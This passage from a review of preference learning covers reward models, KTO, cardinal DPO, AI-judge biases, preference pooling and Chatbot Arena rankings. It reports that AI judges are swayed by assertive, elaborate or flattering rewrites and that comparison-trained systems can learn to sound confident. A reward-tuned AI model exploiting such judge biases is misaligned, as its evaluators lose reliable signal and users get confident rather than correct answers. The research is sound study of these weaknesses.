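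The researchers used these data to train two kinds of reward model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. One used regression to predict the rating of each answer, and the other used the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of answers. A "scaled" version of this loss multiplied the loss for each pair by the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3, so a pair marked "much better" counted three times as much as one marked "slightly better". The researchers tested the models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 tasks in which a model must give the better of two answers a higher score.

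| Training | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ratings of helpfulness, regression | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5% |
| Comparisons with strength, scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7% |
| Ratings first, then comparisons with strength | 93.7% |

Extrapolating the change made by the second stage of the combined training raised its accuracy to 94.1%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the form of the data matters little as long as training uses everything the annotators said. The 0.3-point gap between ratings and scaled comparisons could easily be due to chance. Ratings did about as well as scaled comparisons even though the test consisted entirely of comparisons, which counts in their favour. The way the formula used the stated strength also mattered. Another version, which required the gap in scores to grow with that strength, scored 91.5%, the same as ignoring strength altogether.

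However, the two kinds of data were not independent, because the annotators saw both answers while rating them and chose the better one straight afterwards. Their preferences correlated at 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness ratings. But when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. The comparisons captured distinctions that the five-point scale missed, which may be why combining the two worked best. Wang and colleagues had also tried subtracting ratings to produce preferences, but the results were disappointing for training Bradley-Terry models.

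The researchers cleaned the preference data heavily. They kept the three most similar judgements per task, dropped 10% of tasks because even those three differed too much, and excluded another 22% that had no clear winner. Agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.88 on a measure where 1 is perfect. The design matched the prompts and answers but not the annotators' time. Annotators had already read and rated both answers before comparing them, so the comparison took less time than it would have on its own.

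The regression model's scores stayed roughly between 0 and 4, where 4 still meant "perfectly helpful". A developer could therefore use them to discard every answer below some standard, an advantage that accuracy doesn't measure. The best Bradley-Terry model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 and had no natural zero.

### Learning from single good-or-bad labels

Both of those experiments used numbers as the alternative to comparisons. A simpler alternative is to label each answer on its own as good or bad, and *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to train a language model on such labels. The method is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose *prospect theory* holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

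Like DPO, KTO takes the model's own probabilities as an implied score. Let r be the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), which shows how much more likely answer y has become since the start of training. Training then tries to increase

σ(β(r − z₀)) for a good answer, and σ(β(z₀ − r)) for a bad one

The reference point z₀ measures how far the model has drifted overall from its starting point. DPO doesn't need z₀ because it uses the other answer in the pair as the reference. In practice, KTO estimates z₀ by matching prompts with answers to different prompts. If the model's general drift makes good answers more likely, z₀ rises too, so the training objective doesn't improve. z₀ acts as a threshold on the model's own scale, and the label determines which side of it an answer belongs on.

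Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters and found that KTO did as well or better. The table shows one experiment, in which a model derived from Mistral-7B was trained on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Before | DPO | KTO | KTO, one answer per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
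| BBH (reasoning) | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |

KTO's 13.5-point lead in mathematics is partly due to how little DPO achieved here. KTO's result also depended on its settings, ranging from 43% to 54% when the researchers varied the two main ones. A separate test checked whether KTO was benefiting from paired data. With Llama-7B, the researchers discarded up to 90% of the good answers, so that most bad answers had no good answer to pair with, and KTO still outperformed DPO.

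The labels in these KTO experiments came from comparisons, not from people judging each answer on its own. The researchers took existing pairs and marked the preferred answer "good" and the other "bad", even in the version that used only one answer per prompt. An answer that wins a comparison may still be poor, and a judge who saw it alone might have marked it "bad". The experiments therefore show that a training method can learn from single labels, but not whether people's single labels are as good as their comparisons. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe single labels as more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect, but these experiments do not test that.

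"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" offers several explanations for KTO's success, one of which is that it largely ignores extreme cases. With β at 0.1 and z₀ at 2, a good answer with r = 5 has about 30 times as much influence on training as one with r = 50, which the model has already learned. An answer labelled "good" with r = −46, which the model strongly disfavours, has as little influence as the one with r = 50, and its label may be wrong. DPO, by contrast, gives the most weight to cases where the model strongly disagrees with the label. KTO may also ignore answers that are difficult but correctly labelled.

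If noise is the explanation, the advantage should shrink when the labels are exact. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) obtained exact labels by running programs against their tests. It trained models with DPO on pairs of a passing and a failing program, and with KTO on individually labelled programs from the same pool. The models scored within 1.2 percentage points of each other on all seven measures. This fits the noise explanation, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to settle it.

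Few studies in this literature report logged annotator times. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds on average to choose between two long answers to a difficult request. When they also marked the passages they liked and disliked, they took 455 seconds, or 9% more, so most of the time evidently went on reading. The extra 36 seconds of work provided material for about nine more training pairs. The researchers made these pairs by having a language model rewrite each disliked passage, but no person compared the rewrites with the originals. In Song and colleagues' translation study, by contrast, marking errors side by side took three times as long as choosing. How much time a simple question saves seems to depend on how much of the work is reading. Neither study shows how long a person would need to judge one long answer alone,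 or whether they would read it as carefully without another answer beside it.

### AI judges and irrelevant features

With an AI judge, the resource to count is model calls instead of human time. Researchers in this area call absolute queries *pointwise* and comparison queries *pairwise*.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether an AI judge is easier to fool when it compares two answers than when it scores each one separately. The judges were four open-weight models, two small and two large, from the Llama and Qwen families. The researchers took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, and recorded which answer each judge preferred. They then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its facts, and asked the judges again. The rewritten answer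 won in about 35% of cases when the judges compared the two answers, and in 9% when they scored them separately. The gap was similar for all four judges and all three styles.

These percentages measure how often a judge departs from its own earlier verdict, not how often it is wrong. A second test could measure errors because it used requests with three formatting instructions each, such as a required number of paragraphs, which a program could check. When two answers both followed every instruction and differed only in style, the judges gave them equal scores 85% to 93% of the time. When the judges compared the same answers, they declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although the prompt offered that option and told them to consider only the formatting.

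Scores may be steady partly because they are coarse. A judge that uses seven scores can favour confident answers too slightly to raise any of their scores by a point. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), which examined AI judges of recorded speech, supports this explanation. One judge's scores did not change when the researchers made a recording louder, but in direct comparisons the same judge picked the louder recording 59% of the time.

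A bias does little damage if it never changes a score, but a scale coarse enough to hide the bias will also hide small real differences. A further test by Tripathi and colleagues suggests that coarseness is not the whole explanation. In this test, one answer broke some of the formatting instructions and the other followed them all. Without any rewriting, both comparisons and scores identified the better answer. When the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, the accuracy of comparisons dropped sharply, especially if that answer had broken only one or two instructions, while the accuracy of scores held up. The scale was fine enough to reflect the fault, perhaps because the fault was objective and a judge could find it by checking a single answer against a list, as in Shah and colleagues' spelling task.

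Public chatbot rankings built from comparisons can reward assertive wording. When Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the answers of the three lowest-ranked models to be more assertive, those models rose considerably in a ranking built from comparisons and less in one built from scores. Training a system on such comparisons would also reward it for sounding sure of itself.

### Where comparing helps an AI judge

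Other experiments favour comparisons, though much of the advantage comes from ties in the absolute scores. In *PersEvalBench* (2026), five AI judges assessed whether a chatbot had made appropriate use of what it knew about a user. Each of 403 pairs contained one appropriate answer and one with a known fault. Scores from 1 to 5 ranked the appropriate answer higher in 63.0% of pairs and tied in 35.9%, so they ranked the faulty answer higher in only about 1%. Comparisons were right in 89.0% of pairs. Settling the ties by coin toss would have made the scores right about 81% of the time, so comparisons still captured some differences that the scores missed. Neither method showed whether the faulty answer had used the personal information too much or too little. To identify that, the judge had to label each answer as one of three classes.

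A developer who uses a judge's scores to pick the best of several answers will often find a tie for the top score. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge used only about 20 different scores, and with four answers to choose from, the top score was shared 99% of the time. The researchers then had the judge directly compare the answers in 3,662 pairs that had tied on score although the reference standard preferred one answer. The judge chose correctly in 78.5% of its decisions, with accuracy ranging from 66% when the real difference was small to 94% when it was large.

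*TrustRoboReward* (2026) compared AI judgements with human ones on 1,000 examples of robot behaviour. The paper's own model correlated with the human ratings at 0.55 when comparing and 0.42 when scoring, and the other models also correlated better when comparing. Seeing both answers does not help every AI, however. Wang and colleagues also trained models to read both answers and name the better one. These models reached at most 90.0% on RewardBench, below every model in the earlier table, all of which score each answer separately.

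*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) studied rankings of whole systems instead of single answers, and estimated how much the results depend on the systems themselves and how much on which judge and questions happened to be used. With one judge and a generic scoring rubric, reliability could not exceed 0.62 (1 is perfect), however many test questions the judge saw. A better scoring template raised this limit to 0.80. Comparisons raised it to 0.99, and 24 questions were enough to reach 0.93. But a judge that always prefers the more confident system will also rank systems very reliably, so this result and the one from Tripathi and colleagues can both be true.

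Part of the advantage of comparisons may also come from how people use the scores. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) tested AI reviewers against human scores for academic papers. The advantage of comparisons disappeared once the researchers adjusted for each method's base rate. The AI's scores ordered the papers about as well as comparisons did, but were too high or too low. Someone who only has to sort many papers into those above and below a cut-off can move the cut-off, which takes less work than comparing papers in pairs. This doesn't help to separate two answers with identical scores.

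Sometimes, though, a tie is the right verdict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models gave both answers in a pair nearly the same score, with average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 on a ten-point scale. When the researchers made the models choose a winner, the choice changed from one run to the next on many questions. The 78.5% accuracy in the best-of-several study came from pairs already known to differ. A developer who doesn't know whether two answers differ can repeat the comparison and treat an unstable choice as a tie. Repetition would not catch a mistake the judge makes every time or repair contradictions between pairs. Tripathi and colleagues found that Llama-3 judges broke transitivity in 8% to 11% of tested cases, preferring A to B and B to C but not A to C.

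### Position bias

An AI judge may also prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, the first answer gained an average of 8.6 points from its position, and the effect reached 25 points for one system. If a developer always put the new system first, the bias would be 1.23 times the typical difference the test was meant to detect.

The usual remedy for position bias is to ask twice, with the answers in both orders. Suppose a judge picks an answer 64% of the time when it comes first and 46% of the time when it comes second. The average, 55%, is a fair estimate of how often the judge prefers that answer, if position helps both answers equally. Bansal and colleagues were stricter and counted a pair as a tie if the choice changed with the order. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 to judge research ideas, also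 showed every pair in both orders. Human judges have a milder position bias, if any. Wang and colleagues' annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, but stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Since a person would remember the first showing, it makes more sense to vary the order between people than to ask the same person twice.

Reversing the order of the responses does not stop confident or flattering prose from swaying a judge, because the prose reads the same in either position. Tripathi and colleagues found that 35% of verdicts changed even though they had combined both orders.

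Comparing each pair in both orders also doubles the cost. Scoring five answers takes five calls to the judge, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 20. For Bansal and colleagues, a rating cost about 0.6 cents and a two-way comparison about 1.3 cents.

Scores also have an order effect, which narrows this difference. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) point out that a judge choosing from a written list of scores is answering a multiple-choice question. The models they tested favoured scores at particular places in the list, and when one prompt covered several criteria, the order of the criteria also changed the results. Shuffling the list a few times and averaging the scores reduced the error for most models, but it brought the scores closer to human judgements mainly for the models with the strongest bias.

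## What a bare preference leaves out

When a person picks the better of two answers, the choice doesn't show how much better that answer is, or whether either answer is acceptable. More careful judges wouldn't supply this information, because they are asked only which answer is better.

Suppose a developer is choosing between two versions of a chatbot by comparing their answers to three prompts. On a medical question, version A gives sound advice and version B makes a dangerous error. On the other two prompts, both versions are correct, but B's answers are slightly better written. Whitfill and Slocum, in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, use an example like this and value the medical correction at 100 and each improvement in style at 0.2. By that measure, A is far better, even though B wins two of the three comparisons.

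The gap of 100 would be the same whether A's medical answer was excellent or merely less dangerous than B's, so the developer still wouldn't know whether A's answer was fit to show a patient.

### Two developers with identical data

Whitfill and Slocum's theorem states that no training method can always select the best available model from choices alone. A short proof uses two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to the first prompt, and model 2 gives the better answer to the second. Two developers agree on which answer is better for each prompt. One values the improvement on the first prompt at 100 and the improvement on the second at 1, and so prefers model 1. The other values them at 1 and 100, and so prefers model 2. Both developers would produce the same preference data, however many comparisons they made. Given the same data, a training method picks the same model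 for both developers, and that model is wrong for one of them.

The two developers represent two things a single developer might want, so the theorem isn't about averaging a group's views. Rafailov and colleagues had shown that adding a separate constant to each prompt's scores does no harm. Whitfill and Slocum show that multiplying the scores is also harmless, but only if the multiplier is the same for every prompt, and bare choices would allow it to differ. The lack of a common unit is therefore a more serious problem for a chatbot than the lack of a zero point.

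The theorem matters only when no available model gives the best answer to every prompt, so the developer has to accept worse answers to some prompts to get better answers to others. If one model were best on every prompt, the order of the answers would be enough to identify it. Whitfill and Slocum argue that real training involves such trade-offs. They followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run, and 27% ended with a higher loss than at the start, although the average loss fell. Some of those examples may have got worse through noise or poor generalisation, so the figure doesn't show how often improving one answer requires making another worse.

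The strength of a preference can matter on a single prompt too, because a language model doesn't always give the same answer. *ResponseRank* describes a choice between an action that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic and one that is always mediocre. If the mediocre result scores 0, the good one scores 1, and the risky action goes wrong one time in ten, the better choice depends on the catastrophe's score. At −5, the risky action averages 0.4 and is better. At −20, it averages −1.1 and the mediocre action is better, even though the three results rank in the same order.

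### Whether choice frequencies reveal strength

The Bradley-Terry model infers the strength of a preference from how often each option is chosen. The theorem assumes choices without noise, so the preferred option is chosen every time, however strong the preference.

Whitfill and Slocum answer that people may choose almost unanimously for trivial reasons as well as vital ones. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and accurate health information to dangerous misinformation. If 99% of people choose the better answer in both cases, the Bradley-Terry model gives both a gap of 4.6 points. The result is worse if the medical error is hard to spot, because how often people choose an answer depends partly on how easy the difference is to see. If only 70% of people notice the error and choose the accurate answer, its gap is 0.85 points, and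 the spelling mistake appears to be more than five times as important.

They also point out that preference datasets usually contain only one judgement of each pair, and nobody can calculate a frequency from a single choice. This objection is weaker, because a reward model can learn from many similar pairs. If judges preferred the more polite answer in 60% of the pairs where politeness was the main difference, the model could infer a small gap. *ResponseRank* notes that standard training learns strength entirely through this kind of generalisation, and describes the inference as difficult. More data would help with this problem, but not with the spelling mistake.

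A third argument doesn't work. Whitfill and Slocum asked people to put amounts on their preferences and found that the amounts were more tightly bunched than a logistic distribution. They take this as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. But the logistic curve in that model describes the noise in judgements of one pair, and the model doesn't predict how the gap in value between the two options varies from one pair to another.

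### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to have labelers pick the better answer and then give the most they would pay to get it instead of the other one. Economists call this amount *willingness to pay* and use it to value things that have no market price. The researchers collected more than 25,000 such judgements on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots, and from Anthropic's preference data. For some items, labelers valued the improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1, instead of in money.

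No money changed hands, so the amounts were hypothetical. This would do no harm if people exaggerated every amount by the same factor, because that wouldn't change which model is best. Five labelers did the work, and the researchers divided each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation to put them on a common scale. On a small set that several labelers judged, agreement was about 67%, but this figure doesn't show how closely the amounts matched. The labelers said that giving an amount took 6% to 10% longer than choosing alone. That is a small increase, but it is an anecdotal estimate rather than a logged time.

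To train on the amounts, Whitfill and Slocum changed the DPO loss so that the gap between the two answers' implied scores should match the amount, w:

(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − w)²

If the gap is currently 1 and the labeler offered 6, the loss is 25 and training widens the gap. If the labeler offered only 0.1, the loss is 0.81 and training narrows it. Ordinary DPO would widen both gaps with equal force. The researchers call their version cardinal DPO, or CDPO. It adds the offered amounts and also replaces the logistic loss with a squared error, so comparing it with DPO tests both changes at once.

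The first of three experiments used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for labelers to say which model they preferred overall. Each method weighted a mix of the two models, and it was right if it gave more weight to the one the labelers preferred. Over 401 cases, CDPO was right 90.3% of the time and DPO 83.3%. Their results differed in 48 cases. The reported percentages imply that the labelers had no preference in 12 of these, and that CDPO was right in 32 of the other 36. This is the most direct evidence that the amounts help, but it probably overstates the advantage, because the researchers had piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after it gave promising results.

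In the second experiment, a reward model took the place of people. CDPO learned from the exact difference between two scores, and DPO only from its sign. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with CDPO gave answers with a 50% higher average reward than one trained with DPO, and CDPO did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000. The experiment shows how much accurate amounts could improve training, but it didn't test how accurately people can give them.

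The third experiment trained the same kind of model on the human data. The table gives its results in percentages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an AI model, judged how important each difference was and whether it concerned substance or style.

| Test | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| The same, weighted by importance | 46.0 | 49.0 |
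| Differences of substance only | 44.8 | 47.2 |
| Differences of style only | 66.7 | 55.6 |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8 | 5.9 |

CDPO did better where more was at stake and 11 points worse on style, as expected of a method that gives up small improvements to get large ones. The value of that tradeoff depends on whether the labelers' amounts reflect what the developer wants. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, CDPO won about 55% more often than DPO, but both models lost nearly every comparison, and the paper gives no margin of error.

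Both methods were close to guessing in the top row, which is a reason for caution. The results also depended heavily on β, which controls how far the model may drift. The table uses β = 0.1. At 0.01, CDPO favoured the preferred answer 65% of the time and DPO 50%. At 0.25, both favoured it only 34% of the time, which is worse than chance. CDPO kept its lead on the weighted tests at all three settings, but the results are too unstable to establish how large the benefit is.

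Whitfill and Slocum also report that CDPO's implied score gaps had a 56% lower squared error than DPO's in predicting the amounts on held-out pairs. This test favours CDPO, because it was trained on amounts using squared error, while DPO was trained without them. A model could score better just by getting the typical size of the gaps right. Bansal and colleagues' tests were open to a similar bias.

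A labeler who states a willingness to pay sees both answers and values the difference between them, so the question is a *graded comparison*. None of this is evidence for rating answers one at a time. A labeler's general severity still cancels out in a graded comparison, but the size of a difference can be hard to state, as it was for Guest and colleagues' students.

### Sliders and degrees of preference

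Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) had tried graded comparisons on robots some years earlier. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, they showed people two ways for a robot to serve a drink and asked them to move a slider towards the one they preferred. The robot's reward was a weighted sum of features such as its speed and the height of its path. If the person answers without error, a plain choice rules out the weights on one side of a boundary. A slider position between the two ends also fixes the difference in reward between the two options, relative to the person's strongest preference, which leaves a much narrower range of possible weights.

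In simulations with 20 questions, the match between the learned and true weights was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with a choice that also allowed "about equal", where 1 is a perfect match. Two studies with 18 and 14 people had more mixed results. After ten questions, the models trained on slider answers predicted new answers better, but the new answers also came from sliders. People's ratings of the robot's final behaviour did not differ significantly between the two methods. Participants found plain choices slightly easier and didn't consider the slider more expressive.

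Meta used a coarser scale for its chatbot. According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators chose between two answers and then marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. Meta added a *margin*, m, to the Bradley-Terry loss:

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − m)

If the preferred answer scores 1 point higher, the ordinary loss is 0.31, so the pair has little further influence on training. With a margin of 3, the loss is 2.13, and training keeps pushing the scores apart. Meta tried two sets of margins. The table shows the percentage of held-out pairs on which the reward model scored the annotator's choice higher.

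| Margins, from strongest preference to weakest | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The gains were small, and the margins pushed scores towards two extremes, which Meta warned could disturb reinforcement learning. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta removed the margin for the next generation because its benefit had diminished as the data grew. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA had found no benefit from a margin. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a general account of the method, says that training on preference strength has not become standard practice. Most developers who collect degrees of preference reduce them to a winner and a loser.

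*ResponseRank* tested other signs of strength on a dataset in which four people had judged each pair. Its method ranks comparisons by strength and trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger gaps. Using agreement among the four judges raised accuracy by 3.0 points on RewardBench 2, a later version of the benchmark that Wang and colleagues used. Using annotators' own ratings of strength added 0.6 points, which could be chance. Response time didn't help, perhaps because it included time spent on other questions. However, measuring agreement requires several judges per pair, and Whitfill and Slocum's objection still applies, since people also agree about obvious spelling mistakes.

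These small gains don't contradict the theorem. Held-out pairs and RewardBench test whether a reward model can identify the better answer. The theorem concerns which improvements to give up when a model can't make all of them, and a reward model that identifies the better answer in every pair could still lead to the wrong choice.

### When neither answer is good enough

Even if we know how strongly a labeler prefers one answer to another, we still don't know whether either answer is good. The labeler might strongly prefer a bad answer to a terrible one.

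This problem was common in Meta's safety data, where annotators recorded whether each answer was safe as well as which one they preferred. In 18% of pairs only the preferred answer was safe, in 47% both were safe, and in 35% neither was. For the last group, a reward model trained only on the choices would learn to score the preferred answer higher, but not that it should reject both. Annotators wrote the prompts to provoke unsafe answers, so these proportions would be very different in ordinary use.

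Meta used the safety labels as an extra training signal for its safety reward model. Accuracy on comparisons rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%, but the share of unsafe answers that scored below a fixed cut-off rose from 73.0% to 90.4%. Part of that second rise may come from the scores shifting relative to the cut-off, because comparisons alone don't determine where the cut-off should be. The figures also don't include how many safe answers the model wrongly flagged. Still, a developer who looked only at accuracy on comparisons would have concluded that the labels barely helped.

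The finished system used such a cut-off. During reinforcement learning, the safety model's score replaced the helpfulness score whenever the safety score was below 0.15 or Meta had tagged the prompt as risky. On test data, 89% of the answers below 0.15 were unsafe, and the cut-off caught 55% of all unsafe answers.

Scores learned from comparisons may still partly track absolute quality. When Meta asked people to rate answers from 1 to 7, average reward scores rose with the ratings, and Meta concluded that it could use the scores to judge single answers. The scores can help spot answers that are probably poor, but someone still has to choose the lowest acceptable rating.

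### One score for many people

Preference datasets also lose information by pooling the choices of many people. If 60% of people choose a long answer over a short one, the Bradley-Terry model scores the long answer 0.41 points higher. That could mean that everyone slightly prefers the long answer and sometimes picks the short one, or that 60% always want long answers and 40% never do. A developer might offer two styles in the second case but not in the first.

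Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much satisfaction pooling can cost. They give each person a value between 0 and 1 for every answer and assume that each person's own choices follow the Bradley-Terry model:

P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(s(u(A) − u(B)))

Here u is that person's value for an answer and s is how consistently people choose. At s = 5, someone who values A at 1 and B at 0 picks A 99.3% of the time. The *distortion* of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any permitted policy could achieve to the average value the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that people could on average end up half as satisfied as they might have been.

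Their central example has a small group with strong preferences and a large group with weak, opposing ones. Let s be 5. About 20% of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining 80% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. A's average value is about 0.20, and every other answer's is about 0.08. Yet every answer, including A, wins exactly half of its comparisons. The minority's preference is ten times as strong, but it moves the win rate only four times as far from 50%, because the logistic curve flattens out. If each person answers one question, a learner can't tell A from the rest, however many people take part. With many possible answers, it will almost certainly pick one worth 0.08, when A is worth about 2.5 times as much.

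For large s, this unavoidable distortion is about s/2. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF can do worse, with a distortion of at least about s even when training doesn't limit how far the model moves from its starting point. They treat DPO as equivalent to RLHF, so the same result applies to DPO. When training has to keep the model close to its starting point, the distortion can grow exponentially with s.

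That happens when the answers people compared most often are ones the model is unlikely to give. Take three answers, again with s = 5. A majority of 97% values C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0, while the other 3% values only B, at 1. Nearly all the comparisons are against C. B wins 3.6% of them, mostly because of the 3% who value it, and A wins 3.2%, so the reward model scores B above A. In a direct comparison, A would beat B about 71% of the time, and its average value is more than six times as high. If the starting model hardly ever gives C and training can't move it far, RLHF selects B over A.

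*Nash learning from human feedback* avoids this mistake by using each pair's win rate directly instead of reducing it to scores. The goal is a policy whose answers win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other permitted policy. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion never exceeds the unavoidable level. More comparisons per person wouldn't improve that guarantee, because neither Nash learning nor RLHF records who made which comparison. A method that recorded this, and had each person compare the same pairs many times, could in principle recover everyone's values.

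All these figures are worst cases, and nobody knows how close real preference data come to them. The argument also assumes that one unit of value means the same for everyone. Willingness to pay doesn't provide such a unit, because a dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeler's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, but if one group cared ten times as much as another about every prompt, this would erase the difference.

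### Preferences that go round in a circle

A group's preferences can form a cycle even if each member's are consistent. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices gives all three answers the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, although one answer in each pair actually wins 67% of the time. Whichever answer a chatbot always gave, there would be another that two-thirds of the group preferred. Without a penalty for drift, Nash learning would produce a policy that gives each answer a third of the time, and no other policy would win more than half of its comparisons against it on average.

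Koriyama and Liang consider Nash learning too pessimistic because it optimizes against the strongest possible opponent. They propose a procedure that repeatedly replaces the current answer with another. The chance of moving to an answer depends on how likely the starting model was to give it and how strongly people prefer it to the current one. After many replacements, the share of time spent on each answer stabilizes, and those shares become the new policy.

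They also prove that the choice between these methods matters little when a single score for each answer nearly fits the preferences. The first round of either method then gives almost the same result as RLHF that scores each answer by its average advantage over the starting model's answers. The second round adds most of the correction for cycles, so a developer who can run only two rounds would lose little.

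## Records from deployed chatbots and public voting

In an experiment, researchers choose the prompts and usually pay people to judge the answers. On a public chatbot, users write their own prompts and judge for free, and developers can use those judgements to learn how to score better. Records from public chatbots can therefore reveal problems that an experiment would miss. These records have no control group, because nobody ran the same service at the same time with the other kind of question, so they show how each kind of feedback can fail but not which is better.

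### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into scores

Chatbot Arena opened in April 2023, was later renamed LMArena, and became Arena in January 2026. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) say in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked for comparisons because it is hard to get so many different people to apply one grading standard.

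The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes. It shows some pairs of models more often than others, so it weights each vote to offset the pair's chance of appearing. It reports scores on the chess rating scale, where a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. On 22 November 2026, the text ranking of Arena (2026) contained 9,241,799 votes on 427 models. The top model had 1,527 points and the fifteenth had 1,493, which implies that users would choose the top model over the fifteenth about 55% of the time.

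Chiang and colleagues also tested a rule that picks the pairs whose results would reduce uncertainty the most. In a simulation based on real votes, the rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate the models' win rates to a set precision, while random selection needed 6,800. For estimating the scores, it needed only about 5% fewer votes than random selection.

### What voters overlook

The prompts are far more varied than those in most experiments. Chiang and colleagues sorted them into 600 topics, and the largest topic made up only 1% of them. The voters are less representative. Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mostly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models.

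To check the votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge 160 of the same battles without knowing which model wrote which answer. The students looked up facts and spent three to five minutes on each battle. Ordinary voters agreed with the students 73% to 83% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. The researchers attribute most of the difference to voters making mistakes or missing factual errors. The table shows how often each group preferred GPT-4-Turbo, the stronger model.

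| Opponent | Voters | First student | Second student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 81.2% | 89.4% | 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 76.3% | 82.5% | 89.4% |

Voters also preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B overall, but by about 250 points on the Elo scale used in chess, compared with 330 to 370 points from the students' judgements. Random mistakes by voters shrink the gaps between models without changing their order, but a shared bias towards some feature, such as a confident tone, could also change the order. In July 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard that accounts for factual accuracy as well as preference.

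Arena corrects for some biases by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry model. If answers on the left have an advantage c, the chance that the left answer wins becomes

σ(a − b + c)

where a and b are the two models' latent scores. At c = 0.1, the left answer would win 52.5% of the time between equal models. Fitting c along with the scores keeps the advantage from inflating either model's score. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site made this correction for battles that interrupt an ordinary chat. It also corrected for an advantage that these battles gave to models from the same company as the one the user had been talking to.

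Length and formatting are harder to correct for, because a long answer may win by being thorough or just by looking it, and adjusting for length removes some of both effects. The adjustment may also differ between uses. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes in ordinary chat, and went back to the plain Bradley-Terry model for its search ranking while it studied the difference.

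### Developers who choose their best score

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 appeared on the leaderboard in a different version from the one Meta released. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customized "to optimize for human preference". They added the released version to the site and said they would tighten their rules.

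Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta tested 27 unnamed versions on the site in the month before the release. Google tested 10, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories. A developer could test many versions and publish only the best score. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

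Choosing the best of several scores raises the result even if all the versions are equally good, because scores vary by chance. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between the two entries. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

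Arena replied that the two scores for the identical model had overlapping margins of error. That is true, as one would expect from identical models, but it doesn't answer the objection that a developer can publish the luckier score. The more important disagreement is about how large the advantage is. The paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the simulated spread of scores arbitrarily, and put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

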